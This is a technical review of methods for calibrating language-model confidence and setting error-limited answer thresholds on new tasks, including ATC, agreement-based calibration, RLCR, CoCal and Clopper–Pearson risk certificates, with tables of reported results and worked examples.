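Garg and colleagues also propose a practical method, *average thresholded confidence* (ATC), which assumes neither kind of shift. They use labelled examples from the old task to find the cut-off $t$ at which the share of scores above $t$ equals the model's accuracy. Their estimate of accuracy on the new task is the share of unlabelled inputs that score above the same cut-off:

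$$P_{\text{old}}(s \ge t) = \text{accuracy}_{\text{old}}, \qquad \widehat{\text{accuracy}}_{\text{new}} = P_{\text{new}}(s \ge t).$$

On the ten invented answers from the first section, accuracy is 60%, so the cut-off is 0.88, which six of the ten reach. If four in ten answers on a new task reached 0.88, the estimated accuracy would be 40%.

The table gives the average error, in percentage points, of three estimates on image and text classifiers after temperature scaling on the old data. The Entity-13 and Nonliving-26 rows use photographs sorted into broad categories, and "new kinds" means the test photographs show kinds of object missing from the training data.

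| Data | Mean confidence | Weighting by confidence | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 6.5 | 0.8 |
| Entity-13, same kinds of object | 10.9 | 11.1 | 4.2 |
| Entity-13, new kinds of object | 21.6 | 22.0 | 6.6 |
| Nonliving-26, new kinds of object | 29.9 | 31.5 | 18.3 |

The mean-confidence column also shows whether a temperature carries over, since a calibrated model's mean confidence equals its accuracy. On new kinds of object, mean confidence and accuracy differed by 22 to 30 points. ATC's estimates were more accurate in every row, but an error of 18 points is still too large for most uses. Garg and colleagues state that ATC, like every other method, must fail on some shifts.

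ATC estimates accuracy over all inputs, not the risk above a threshold. Its cut-off of 0.88 gives the right accuracy for the invented answers because the one wrong answer among the six at or above it offsets the one right answer among the four below. On a new task with ten answers, four of them above the cut-off and four of them correct, ATC would correctly estimate 40% accuracy. But the correct answers could be the four above the cut-off, or one could be above it and three below. The risk at a threshold of 0.88 would be 0% in the first case and 75% in the second.

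To turn an accuracy estimate into a threshold, an operator needs a further assumption, such as prior shift between correct and wrong answers. Under that assumption, a fall in accuracy from 75% to 50% meant raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.964. A wrong assumption is a larger risk than an error in the estimate, because the result isn't very sensitive to such errors. If the true accuracy were 43.4%, 6.6 points below the estimate, answers at the new threshold would be right 87% of the time instead of 90%.

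### Using agreement in place of labels

An operator can also generate new data by asking a language model the same question twice. If the model tends to repeat correct answers and vary its wrong ones, the rate of agreement can serve as a proxy for accuracy. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) use this agreement to fit a calibration map. They sample two answers to each unlabelled question and record a 1 if the answers match and a 0 if they don't, then fit isotonic regression to these values as if they were labels for the first answer.

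A single match is weak evidence about one question, but the average over many questions is informative. If 100 answers have a raw confidence near 0.9 and the second sample matches 70 of them, the map turns 0.9 into about 0.7. Once the map is fitted, the system needs only one answer per question.

The raw score can be a token probability or the output of a small model that predicts agreement from the language model's internal activations. Zollo and colleagues tested both on nine open reasoning models with up to 14 billion parameters, using two mathematics datasets and three sets of general or scientific questions. Some models could not follow the answer format on the general questions, so 36 combinations of model and dataset remained. Each calibration set had 400 unlabelled questions from the same dataset as the test questions.

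| Confidence score | ECE, mathematics | ECE, other questions | AUROC, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, raw | 0.135 | 0.401 | 0.635 |
| Token probability, raw | 0.102 | 0.293 | 0.655 |
| Token probability, calibrated on agreement | 0.045 | 0.094 | 0.647 |
| Learned score, calibrated on agreement | 0.046 | 0.119 | 0.685 |
| Agreement with 100 further samples | 0.037 | 0.144 | 0.836 |
| Learned score, calibrated on labels | 0.038 | 0.064 | 0.732 |

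Agreement removed more than half of the calibration error in token probabilities without labels. On mathematics, it did nearly as well as using labels.

The map should be fitted on questions from the new task, though. When Zollo and colleagues fitted the token-probability map on one mathematics dataset and tested it on the other, ECE was 0.140, worse than for the raw score. Between the other question sets, ECE was 0.180, about twice that of a map fitted on the same dataset. The learned score had lower ECE in both cases, at 0.095 and 0.157. Since the method needs only questions, an operator can usually avoid this problem by sampling two answers to each of a few hundred questions from the new task.

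The assumption fails when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer. Zollo and colleagues split the gap between confidence and accuracy into two parts. At each calibrated confidence $C$,

$$\bigl|\text{accuracy} - C\bigr| \le \bigl|\text{agreement} - C\bigr| + \bigl|\text{accuracy} - \text{agreement}\bigr|.$$

They prove that the first part shrinks towards zero, on average, as the number of unlabelled questions grows. The proven rate is slow, since halving the bound takes more than 64 times as many questions. The second part doesn't shrink. If a model repeats 80% of its answers but only 60% are correct, its mean confidence will be about 0.80 however many questions the operator samples, and a threshold of 0.75 could accept far too many errors.

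The results outside mathematics suggest that this gap matters in practice. Even agreement with 100 further samples had an ECE of 0.144 there, so more sampling would not have removed the error. Part of the error may come from grading, because answers were compared with each other under one rule and marked correct under another. But models do repeat mistakes, as one did in the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues. TruthfulQA would be a harder test because its questions target common misconceptions, but it wasn't among the five datasets.

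Zollo and colleagues also ranked answers by the learned score, discarded between 5% and 90% of them, and compared mean confidence with accuracy among the rest, which is the comparison that matters most for a threshold. Mean confidence was much closer to accuracy with the learned score than with raw token probabilities or stated confidence. But they averaged over all 36 combinations, so overconfidence on one dataset could cancel underconfidence on another.

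### Learning from many labelled tasks

An operator who has labels for many earlier tasks can try to predict the correction a new one needs. In *Thermometer*, Shen, Das and colleagues (2024) do this for temperature scaling by training a small network that takes a language model's internal representation of a question and outputs a temperature. For each labelled task, they average these temperatures over its questions, apply the average to the whole task, and adjust the network so that the resulting probabilities fit the correct answers better. For a new task, they use the network's average output over the unlabelled questions as the temperature. They found that one temperature per dataset worked better than a separate one for each question.

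The method assumes that the link between the questions and the best temperature is the same on the new task as on the old ones. Shen and colleagues describe it as a step towards universal calibration that works for a "similar but new task". They report that it had lower calibration error than competing methods across several benchmarks and reduced speed by about 0.5%. A network trained on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model also improved the calibration of the 70-billion-parameter version.

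It is harder to know in advance whether a task is similar enough. In the earlier study of small models, the best temperature for one model was about nine times as high on TruthfulQA as on science questions. The network would have to predict from the questions alone that the model will be badly overconfident. Each labelled task effectively provides only one example of a best temperature, so thousands of labels from a few tasks may not help much.

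A related experiment by Garg and colleagues supports this caution. They used labelled data from several shifts to fit a line that predicts accuracy from the change in mean confidence. On photographs of new kinds of living things, the line reduced the average error in predicted accuracy from 24.4 to 13.3 points. ATC's average error was 10.2 points, without any labels from shifted data.

*Multicalibration* prepares for new populations without predicting anything about them. A model is multicalibrated if its confidence is calibrated within each of many groups of inputs, as well as overall. Kim and colleagues proposed in 2022 to use this property for populations that nobody has seen yet. The reasoning follows from the weights for covariate shift. Let $C$ be the confidence and $Y$ the correctness of an answer. If a new population has weights $w(x)$, then

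$$E_{\text{new}}\bigl[(Y - C)\,\mathbf{1}\{C \ge \tau\}\bigr] = E_{\text{old}}\bigl[w(x)\,(Y - C)\,\mathbf{1}\{C \ge \tau\}\bigr].$$

When the weights are constant within each group, multicalibration makes the right-hand side zero. Accuracy above any threshold then equals mean confidence above it, whatever the proportions of the groups in the new population. In the model with clear and ambiguous questions, for example, a confidence of 0.8 for both kinds is calibrated for only one mix, but 0.95 for clear questions and 0.50 for ambiguous ones is calibrated for any mix. With these confidences, a preset threshold of 0.9 would accept only the clear questions, with a risk of 5% however common they were.

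The operator therefore doesn't need to estimate weights or even collect unlabelled inputs from the new task. But someone must choose the groups beforehand and label enough examples in each. The guarantee still assumes covariate shift. If clear questions become harder on the new task, the confidence of 0.95 will be too high.

*Calibrated Variant Effect Prediction at the Residue Level Using Conditional Score Distributions* (2025) applies the idea in genetics, to models that predict whether a change in a protein causes disease. These models can look calibrated overall and still be miscalibrated for particular kinds of position in the protein. Correcting the scores separately for each kind of position removed this miscalibration and raised AUROC for several models. AUROC can rise because separate maps can change the order of cases from different groups, which a single increasing map cannot do.

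### A guarantee that "remains valid under distribution shift"

Adding a risk certificate to a threshold doesn't remove the need for such assumptions. *Trusted Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Oehri, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) claims in its abstract that its system, UniCR, "remains valid under distribution shift". UniCR combines several signals, such as token probabilities, agreement between samples and support from retrieved documents, into one calibrated confidence. It then sets a threshold using conformal risk control, which is related to conformal prediction but limits an average loss instead of how often a range misses the true value.

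In the paper's own, more limited account of the method, the guarantee requires the calibration examples and the new ones to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. Oehri and colleagues acknowledge that a large shift may violate this, but later write that the guarantee holds even under extreme shift and that only coverage suffers. The example of tasks A and C contradicts this later claim, because identical scores give identical coverage while the risk rises.

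The tests of UniCR under shift held out certain subjects or recent items. UniCR reportedly stayed within its risk target and lost 1 to 3 percentage points of coverage, while systems without risk control either missed the target or lost 4 to 8 points. The discussion of these tests gives no risk figures and attributes the validity of the risk control to the method. The tests may show that UniCR tolerates moderate changes of topic, but they don't support a general guarantee.

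There is also a problem with the threshold formula, which is

$$\tau = 1 - \mathrm{Quantile}_{1-\alpha}\bigl\{1 - c_i : \text{answer } i \text{ is wrong}\bigr\}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, this threshold accepts about 95% of the wrong answers in the calibration set. With $\alpha$ in place of $1-\alpha$, it would accept about 5% of them, which is probably what Oehri and colleagues intended. But the corrected formula would still limit only the share of wrong answers that are accepted, not the error rate among accepted answers. Suppose a model is wrong half of the time, and a threshold accepts 5% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. The error rate among accepted answers is then 2.5/12.5, or 20%, even without any shift.

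It is therefore unclear how UniCR reached the risks of 4.8% to 5.3% that the paper reports for a 5% target. Most of the author email addresses in the paper also use the placeholder domain "example", so the results need independent confirmation before anyone relies on them.

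## Can a model be trained so that its confidence means the same on every task?

Most of the corrections in the previous section adjust the model's confidence without changing the model itself. A developer who can train the model could instead reward it for stating accurate probabilities. If the model learned to do this for any question, an operator could use a preset threshold on every task without fitting a new calibration map.

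### Why accurate probabilities earn the best score

A *proper scoring rule* scores confidence in such a way that stating the true probability gives the best expected result. The Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between confidence and outcome, is a simple example. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being correct and the model states a confidence of $q$, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

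Only the first term depends on $q$, and it is smallest when $q = p$. If an answer has a 70% chance of being correct, stating 0.7 gives an expected penalty of 0.21, stating 0.9 gives 0.25, and stating 1 gives 0.30.

Some reasonable-looking penalties encourage overconfidence instead. If the penalty were the absolute difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), the average penalty on answers that are right 70% of the time would be 0.42 for stating 0.7 and only 0.30 for stating 1. A model trained on that penalty would learn to state a confidence of 1 for any answer more likely to be right than wrong.

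The average Brier penalty is lowest when the model's confidence on each question matches its probability of being correct, as far as the model can tell questions apart. Matching on each question is a stronger property than calibration, and it holds up under covariate shift. But training only penalises mismatches on the training questions. On unfamiliar questions, the model's confidence depends on what it has learned to treat as a sign of uncertainty, so only tests on new tasks can show whether that confidence is accurate.

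### Adding the Brier score to the reward

Developers often train models to reason by reinforcement learning. The model tries many answers, and training strengthens the behaviour that earned the most reward. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so it encourages guessing, as most benchmarks do. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier penalty from this reward. With $Y = 1$ for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one,

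$$R = Y - (q - Y)^2, \qquad E[R] = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The expected reward is highest when the model picks the answer with the largest probability $p$ of being correct and states a confidence of $q = p$. The reward needs the term for correctness because the Brier penalty alone would favor deliberately wrong answers. Under that penalty, a wrong answer with a confidence of 0 scores 0, while an answer with a 60% chance of being correct has an expected score of −0.24 at best. With both terms, the wrong answer still scores 0, but the other answer's best expected score rises to 0.36.

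Damani and colleagues prove that their result extends to other proper scoring rules as long as the penalty is bounded. The log score is a proper scoring rule, but its penalty has no upper limit. With the log score, the same answer would earn 0.60 for correctness and lose 0.67 for uncertainty, so the deliberately wrong answer would again score higher.

They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, and applied it to Qwen2.5-7B. The model reasons, answers, writes an analysis of its uncertainty and then states a confidence. The researchers trained one version on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They trained another version on 15,000 mathematics problems. The table compares RLCR with the usual reward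 alone, and with the usual reward plus the better of two separate classifiers that predict whether an answer is correct. The unseen tasks are six question sets for the HotpotQA version and five for the mathematics version, and include trivia, science and common-sense questions.

| Training | ECE, familiar task | ECE, unseen tasks | AUROC, unseen tasks | Accuracy, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
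| HotpotQA: before training | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 53.3% |
| HotpotQA: usual reward | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 53.9% |
| HotpotQA: usual reward and classifier | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 53.9% |
| HotpotQA: RLCR | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 56.2% |
| Mathematics: before training | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 47.8% |
| Mathematics: usual reward | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 52.5% |
| Mathematics: usual reward and classifier | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 52.5% |
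| Mathematics: RLCR | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 50.9% |

The usual reward worsened calibration on unseen tasks, while RLCR roughly halved the calibration error. Most of this gain came from the reward rather than the written analysis, since the HotpotQA version's ECE on unseen tasks rose only from 0.21 to 0.26 when it skipped the analysis. RLCR beat a separate classifier slightly on ECE and by more on ranking.

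Even so, the HotpotQA version's calibration error was seven times as high on unseen tasks as on the task it was trained on. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the error on new tasks is often still high.

They also detected this overconfidence without labels, by sampling several answers to the same question and adding up the model's confidence in each distinct answer. Only one answer can be correct, so the total should not exceed 1. It was close to 1 on HotpotQA but above 1 on unseen tasks. An operator could run this check on a new task, but passing it would be weak evidence of calibration, because a model that always repeats the same wrong answer with a confidence of 0.9 also passes.

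### Different kinds of task

*Confidence is Not Universal* (ICML 2026) argues that confidence training cannot carry over to every task. It divides tasks into two families, one centred on reasoning and the other on retrieving or copying information. Training a model's stated confidence on one task helped on other tasks in the same family, but made both calibration and accuracy worse on tasks in the other family.

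The proposed explanation is that a single number covers two kinds of uncertainty. A model can be unsure whether its reasoning is sound or whether it has found the right evidence. When the researchers trained the model to treat these separately, using only ordinary fine-tuning on examples, confidence again carried over between the families.

*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) also finds a divide between reasoning and recall. It trained a classifier on features of the reasoning that models write when judging their own confidence. The classifier's average AUROC was 0.66 when transferred between two mathematics benchmarks, but it performed at chance between computation and factual recall. Transfer could also fail within a family of tasks. A classifier trained on SQuAD, a set of factual questions, reached 0.67 on legal questions, but one trained on the legal questions reached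 only 0.51 on SQuAD.

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, found a similar limit with a method that estimates confidence before the model answers. Kale trained a probe on the model's internal activations after it had answered, then trained a second predictor to reproduce the probe's output from the activations before the answer. Across five open models, this reduced ECE on factual questions from 0.161 to 0.133. The probe itself reached 0.104. The predictor also improved calibration on unseen datasets from the same domain, most clearly for factual recall. It performed substantially worse when transferred between domains, such as from factual recall to mathematics.

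Kale's samples were balanced so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of any dataset. The tests therefore exclude large changes in base accuracy, which can harm a threshold's reliability the most.

*Confidence over Time* (2026) uses another signal, how confidence rises and falls during a response. Patterns from another task gave clearly worse calibration than patterns from the task itself, though patterns typical of wrong answers carried over better than those typical of right ones.

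The results of Damani and colleagues are hard to reconcile with a strict division between the two families of tasks. HotpotQA requires a model to find evidence in supplied paragraphs, yet training on it reduced the average error on a group of tasks that included mathematics. But HotpotQA may belong partly to both families, because it also requires some reasoning to combine facts. The training could also have increased the error on some tasks in the group even though the average fell.

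### From mathematics to factual questions

*Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for transfer between domains. Its method, CoCal, trains a small separate network to probe a language model's internal activations. The network learns from the answers the language model produces during reinforcement learning, so its training data includes many early mistakes as well as later successes. The language model is still trained with the usual reward.

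Ni and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and its companion network on about 40,000 mathematics problems, then tested both on five sets of factual questions. The table shows results for one version of CoCal and, for comparison, the ECE of an RLCR model from the same study.

| Questions | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | AUROC | ECE, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of five sets | 63.8% | 0.593 | 0.103 | 0.884 | 0.105 |
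| SQuAD | 31.7% | 0.352 | 0.037 | 0.738 | 0.284 |
| ComplexWebQuestions | 34.2% | 0.331 | 0.032 | 0.707 | 0.354 |
| WebQuestions | 57.1% | 0.442 | 0.143 | 0.700 | 0.345 |

ECE averaged 0.104 for CoCal and 0.354 for RLCR over all five factual sets, although the two were almost equal on mathematics. CoCal's average implies an ECE of about 0.15 on the two sets not in the table, where the model was right on only 11% and 22% of questions.

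Comparing these results with a constant score shows how much of this is real transfer. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.638, the model's accuracy on mathematics, would have produced an average ECE of 0.326 on the factual sets. CoCal did far better, so its confidence did fall when the questions became harder. The RLCR model's ECE was 0.354, worse than the 0.236 it would have had with a constant set to its own accuracy on mathematics. But a constant of about 0.32, chosen with hindsight, would have had an ECE of 0.117, almost as low as CoCal's. CoCal's clearer advantage over a constant is that it ranks answers. Another version of it had an average AUROC of 0.726 on the factual sets.

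CoCal's low ECE may also come partly from training targets that bias it toward underconfidence. In the version shown in the table, the target for a wrong answer is 0, but the target for a correct one is the fraction of the model's attempts at that question that were correct. If the model succeeds on 70% of its attempts, the average target is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, well below its actual success rate. The network therefore learns to be underconfident, which helps on any new task where it would otherwise be overconfident. A version trained with plain right-or-wrong targets was better calibrated on mathematics but had twice the ECE on SQuAD, at 0.074.

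CoCal also carried over between versions of the same language model. When Ni and colleagues trained the network at one stage of reinforcement learning and used it at another, ECE stayed between 0.092 and 0.119. Transfer to models trained with RLCR was less consistent, probably because that training changes how the model writes its answers. The method requires access to the model's activations, which rules out most commercial models.

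The study also raises doubts about whether RLCR preserves accuracy. Damani and colleagues found almost no loss on mathematics, but in this test the RLCR model scored 9.9 percentage points below one trained with the usual reward.

### A lower calibration error is not a working threshold

Damani et al., Ni et al. and Kale et al. all measured ECE and AUROC, and *Confidence is Not Universal* reports calibration and accuracy. An operator with a preset threshold needs to know the risk of error among answers whose confidence is above it, which none of these metrics gives.

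CoCal's ECE on SQuAD was 0.037, which is excellent for a new domain. But its mean confidence was only 0.352, so few answers are likely to have reached a threshold of 0.9. If 10% of all answers did, the bound from earlier in the report allows the accuracy of those answers to differ from their mean confidence by as much as 37 percentage points. The real difference may be much smaller, but the ECE cannot rule out a large breach of a 10% risk budget.

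The figures for RLCR are less encouraging, because an average gap of 0.21 or 0.25 on unseen tasks exceeds many risk budgets even when the system answers every question. The training clearly makes confidence more informative on new tasks, which could make a threshold fitted there more useful, but none of these results shows that an operator could skip the fitting.

### Calibration without training for it

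Standard pretraining already uses a proper scoring rule, the log score. It produces a *base model*, which has only learned to predict the next token in large amounts of text. This training should calibrate the model's predictions of single tokens, but an operator cares about the meaning of the answer, which many different sentences can express.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) show in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that base models are often calibrated over meanings too. They sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those that meant the same. If 35 of the 50 name Paris as the capital of France, in whatever words, the confidence is 0.70. The prediction counts as correct if the largest group has the right answer.

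Suppose a miscalibrated model is right only 60% of the time on questions where its largest group of answers holds 70% of the probability. Making the answers in that group somewhat less likely on all such questions would lower its training penalty. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would lower its penalty. They assume that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy to learn.

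This adjustment has to change the probabilities from the first token onwards, so it is easy only if the model can predict the distribution of its answers before it starts writing. It probably can for a question about a capital city, but it usually has to do the working before it can predict the answer to a long calculation. The proof covers only part of this argument, so the rest depends on experiments.

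They ran more than 650 tests, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. Nearly all the base models, whatever their size, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. This held even on SimpleQA, where language models make many errors. This is the closest any result in this section comes to a confidence that means the same on every task.

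Two common practices can break this calibration:

- **Further training on preferences or rewards.** Many models trained to follow instructions were overconfident. In one family based on Mistral-7B, the version fine-tuned on example answers stayed fairly well calibrated. A version that then learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers did not.
- **Step-by-step reasoning on mathematics.** Base models became underconfident, because the most common answer was almost always right but often had only a modest share of the samples. A preset threshold would then reject many correct answers. Instruction-trained models that reasoned step by step were overconfident on the harder problems, which is the more dangerous error.

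Reasoning can also make stated confidence less reliable. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated its confidence before and after solving logic problems. Its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.341 to 0.472, and its AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695. GPT-5.4 had an ECE of 0.483 on logic before solving the problems. Both models had a lower ECE on TriviaQA.

Nakkiran and colleagues also have to assume that the model has no easy improvement left on each test dataset separately, because pretraining lowers the average penalty over all the training text, which could leave a model overconfident on one task and underconfident on another. They consider this assumption plausible when text like the dataset makes up a reasonable share of the training data. It is less plausible for a company's internal documents or an unusual format.

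An operator can partly check the explanation on a new task without labels. The researchers gave base models a small amount of extra training to predict the distribution of their own answers from the question alone. On school mathematics, models that learned this easily were also better calibrated. But the check requires sampling 50 answers to every question, which takes a lot of compute, and the researchers tested base models, while most deployed products use instruction-trained ones.

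### Do models act on a stated threshold?

Accurate confidence is more useful if the model acts on it, but the small models in Moon's tests hardly responded to a threshold stated in the prompt. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, ran a similar test with ten models from 2025. They told the models the penalty for a wrong answer instead of the threshold, and scored them by the rule Kalai and colleagues proposed, in which abstaining earns 0. Under this rule, a penalty of 10 points gives a threshold of 0.91, and a penalty of 100 gives 0.99.

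As the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100, the models kept answering nearly everything, and their stated confidence hardly changed. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold themselves, using each model's stated confidence. The table shows results for five models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. The results are averaged over penalties of 10 points or more and rescaled to make the penalties comparable.

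| Model | ECE | Score when the model decides | Score with the threshold applied from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.499 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.580 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.479 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 0.474 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Qwen3-Next, with reasoning | 0.816 | −0.790 | −0.369 |

The outside threshold improved the score of all ten models, and Wang and colleagues conclude that models have useful information about their uncertainty but fail to act on it. But all ten scores were still negative, so abstaining on every question would have scored higher. A negative score also means that, for at least one penalty, the answers above the threshold were right less often than the threshold requires. Unlike the training studies, this study directly tested a preset threshold, and raw stated confidence did not meet it reliably.

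Rewarding abstention may work better than punishing errors. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, asked models for an answer and a confidence, and announced a payoff of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know". They also gave the model five general principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. At these payoffs, answering is worthwhile if

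$$p - (1-p) > 0.4 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > 0.7.$$

A calibrated model that followed this rule would have a risk of at most 30%. On PopQA, the risk was 35.5% for GPT-5 mini, 32.2% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 51.5% for Llama 3 8B. The prompt still helped GPT-5 mini, whose risk was 53.3% without any of these instructions.

GPT-5 mini's results under more extreme payoffs show that it was not calculating a threshold. The error rates below correspond to a version of the prompt without the five principles, and the coverage figures follow from the other rates Zong and colleagues report.

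| Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Best threshold | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 0.70 | 69% | 41.8% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 0.01 | 75% | 44.5% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 0.99 | 69% | 42.5% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | never answer | 43% | 28.5% |

Making the penalty for errors a hundred times as large changed almost nothing. A large reward for abstaining did make the model more cautious, but it still answered 43% of the questions when it should have answered none. An operator could use such rewards and penalties to make a model more or less cautious, but would have to measure the resulting risk.

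Letting the model decide had no consistent advantage over an outside threshold either. Zong and colleagues ranked answers by stated confidence and kept the same share as when the model decided. Compared with the model's own decisions, this gave lower risk for GPT-5 mini (32.3%), slightly higher risk for Gemini (33.0%) and clearly higher risk for Llama (57.1%). They also describe a way to set a threshold on stated confidence with a risk certificate, which requires labelled examples.

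## How many labels does a new task need?

The number depends on what the labels are for. A few dozen are often enough to fit a calibration map, but certifying that risk stays within a set limit usually takes hundreds, and sometimes thousands. An operator can also fit a threshold on a small sample without certifying the risk, but the risk then often exceeds the limit.

### Labels for a calibration map

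A map with one or two parameters needs few labels, because every labelled answer helps to estimate them, whatever its confidence. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) tested this on the typed decision model Laya, with questions grouped by format, such as choices among 11 or more options. With 10 labelled items per group, temperature scaling gave an average ECE of 0.089, and 320 items per group lowered this only to 0.078. Platt scaling had a lower ECE than temperature scaling with 40 or more items, and reached 0.046 with 320. Isotonic regression needed 80 items for an improvement that Platt scaling achieved with 20 and temperature scaling with 10.

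In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), 50 labelled examples were enough to reduce calibration error substantially on several sets of mathematics questions. In *Auditing Routing Entropy as an Uncertainty Signal in Attention-Residual Transformers* (2026), temperature scaling gave an image classifier an expected calibration error of 0.024 with 250 labels and 0.011 with 5,000.

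However, these labels provide little information about the risk above a strict threshold. If a system answers 10% of questions, a calibration set of 50 contains about five answers above the threshold. Even if all five are correct, the true risk could plausibly be as high as 45%.

### Labels for a fitted threshold

In tests by Guo and colleagues, ten labels per benchmark were enough to raise Jev's median F1, but keeping to a risk budget is harder. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) used about a hundred labels per language to fit thresholds for a 5% risk budget on MASSIVE, a set of voice-assistant requests in 51 languages. Over 200 random splits of the data, the risk on held-out requests exceeded the budget 47% of the time.

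A failure rate near one half is unsurprising because the operator picks the lowest threshold whose observed risk is within the budget. The observed risk is therefore usually just below the budget, and the true risk is about as likely to be above it as below. Searching many thresholds also favours those whose observed risk is below their true risk by chance. For example, a threshold with a true risk of 25% has a 26% chance of producing at most 10 wrong answers among 50 accepted, which would satisfy a 20% budget. With more labels, the true risk typically exceeds the budget by less, but it does so almost as often.

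### A risk certificate, step by step

A risk certificate adds a margin for this kind of luck. Shen uses a standard procedure based on the Clopper–Pearson bound, which dates from 1934:

1. Fix $m$ candidate thresholds before looking at any labels, and choose an acceptable probability $\delta$ that the certificate is wrong, usually 5%.
2. For each candidate, count the labelled answers it accepts, $n$, and the errors among them, $k$.
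3. Find the highest risk $u$ at which $k$ or fewer errors would still occur with probability $\delta/m$:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} u^i (1-u)^{n-i} = \frac{\delta}{m}.$$

4. Use the lowest threshold whose bound $u$ is within the risk budget. If no threshold passes, the system defers every question.

Dividing $\delta$ by $m$ corrects for the number of candidates, since each one is another chance for a bad threshold to pass by luck.

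Suppose an operator has 200 labelled answers, a 20% budget and four candidates. With $\delta = 0.05$, each bound uses a probability of 0.0125.

| Threshold | Accepted | Errors | Observed risk | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 40 | 2 | 5.0% | 18.8% |
| 0.80 | 80 | 7 | 8.8% | 18.5% |
| 0.70 | 120 | 18 | 15.0% | 23.8% |
| 0.60 | 160 | 30 | 18.8% | 26.7% |

Without a certificate, the operator would choose 0.60 and answer 80% of questions. The lowest threshold with a certificate is 0.80, which answers 40%.

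The smallest possible certificate has no errors. If the true risk is $u$, the chance of $n$ correct answers in a row is $(1-u)^n$. With a single candidate, the bound is therefore $1 - \delta^{1/n}$, and it is within a budget $r$ when

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-r)}.$$

The table gives this minimum for $\delta = 0.05$.

| Risk budget | One candidate | 20 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 27 |
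| 10% | 29 | 57 |
| 5% | 59 | 117 |
| 1% | 299 | 597 |

These minimums count only accepted answers, so you need more labels than that. If a threshold accepts a quarter of the questions, getting 29 accepted answers takes about 116 labels. Each error among the accepted answers also raises the minimum. With one candidate threshold and a 10% error budget, the first error raises it from 29 to 46, and the second raises it to 61.

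### Why an 8% error rate can fail a 10% budget

With 200 labels per task, only three of Shen's 22 combinations of model and task received a certificate at a 20% budget:

| Model and task | Coverage | Risk on test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, science questions | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, science questions | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% |

At a 10% budget, none did, although Qwen2.5-14B's risk on the science questions was only 8.1%. At that rate, 200 answers would contain about 16 errors. The upper bound for 16 errors is 11.9%, which is over the budget even with a single candidate.

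With a single candidate threshold, the model would pass if it made at most 12 errors in 200, which would happen by luck about 17% of the time. But every confidence value a model used was a candidate, and models used about 20 values on average. With 20 candidates, the limit is 8 errors and the chance of passing is below 2%. A stricter threshold would help only if it removed errors much faster than correct answers, which is difficult with an AUROC of 0.655.

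Luck may also have mattered at the 20% budget. Gemma3-12B received no certificate on the science questions, while Qwen2.5-7B received one despite a higher error rate (12.1% versus 10.8%). With 20 candidates, a model that answers all 200 questions can make at most 24 errors to receive a certificate. A model with a true error rate of 10.8% would make more than 24 errors about a quarter of the time.

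The number of labels depends mainly on the gap between the budget $r$ and the true risk $R$. For an even chance of a certificate, the threshold must accept roughly

$$n \approx \frac{z^2\, r(1-r)}{(r-R)^2}$$

labelled answers, where $z$ is 1.64 for one candidate at $\delta = 0.05$. For a 10% budget, this is about 100 answers if the true risk is 5%, 600 if it is 8% and 2,400 if it is 9%. With 20 candidates, $z$ is 2.81 and all three numbers nearly triple.

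A more accurate classifier can pass with many more candidates. In Gogulapati's image test, a threshold accepted 938 labelled images with 50 errors, an observed risk of 5.3%. The upper bound on the risk was 8.5%, so the threshold met the 10% budget. It accepted 94% of the test images.

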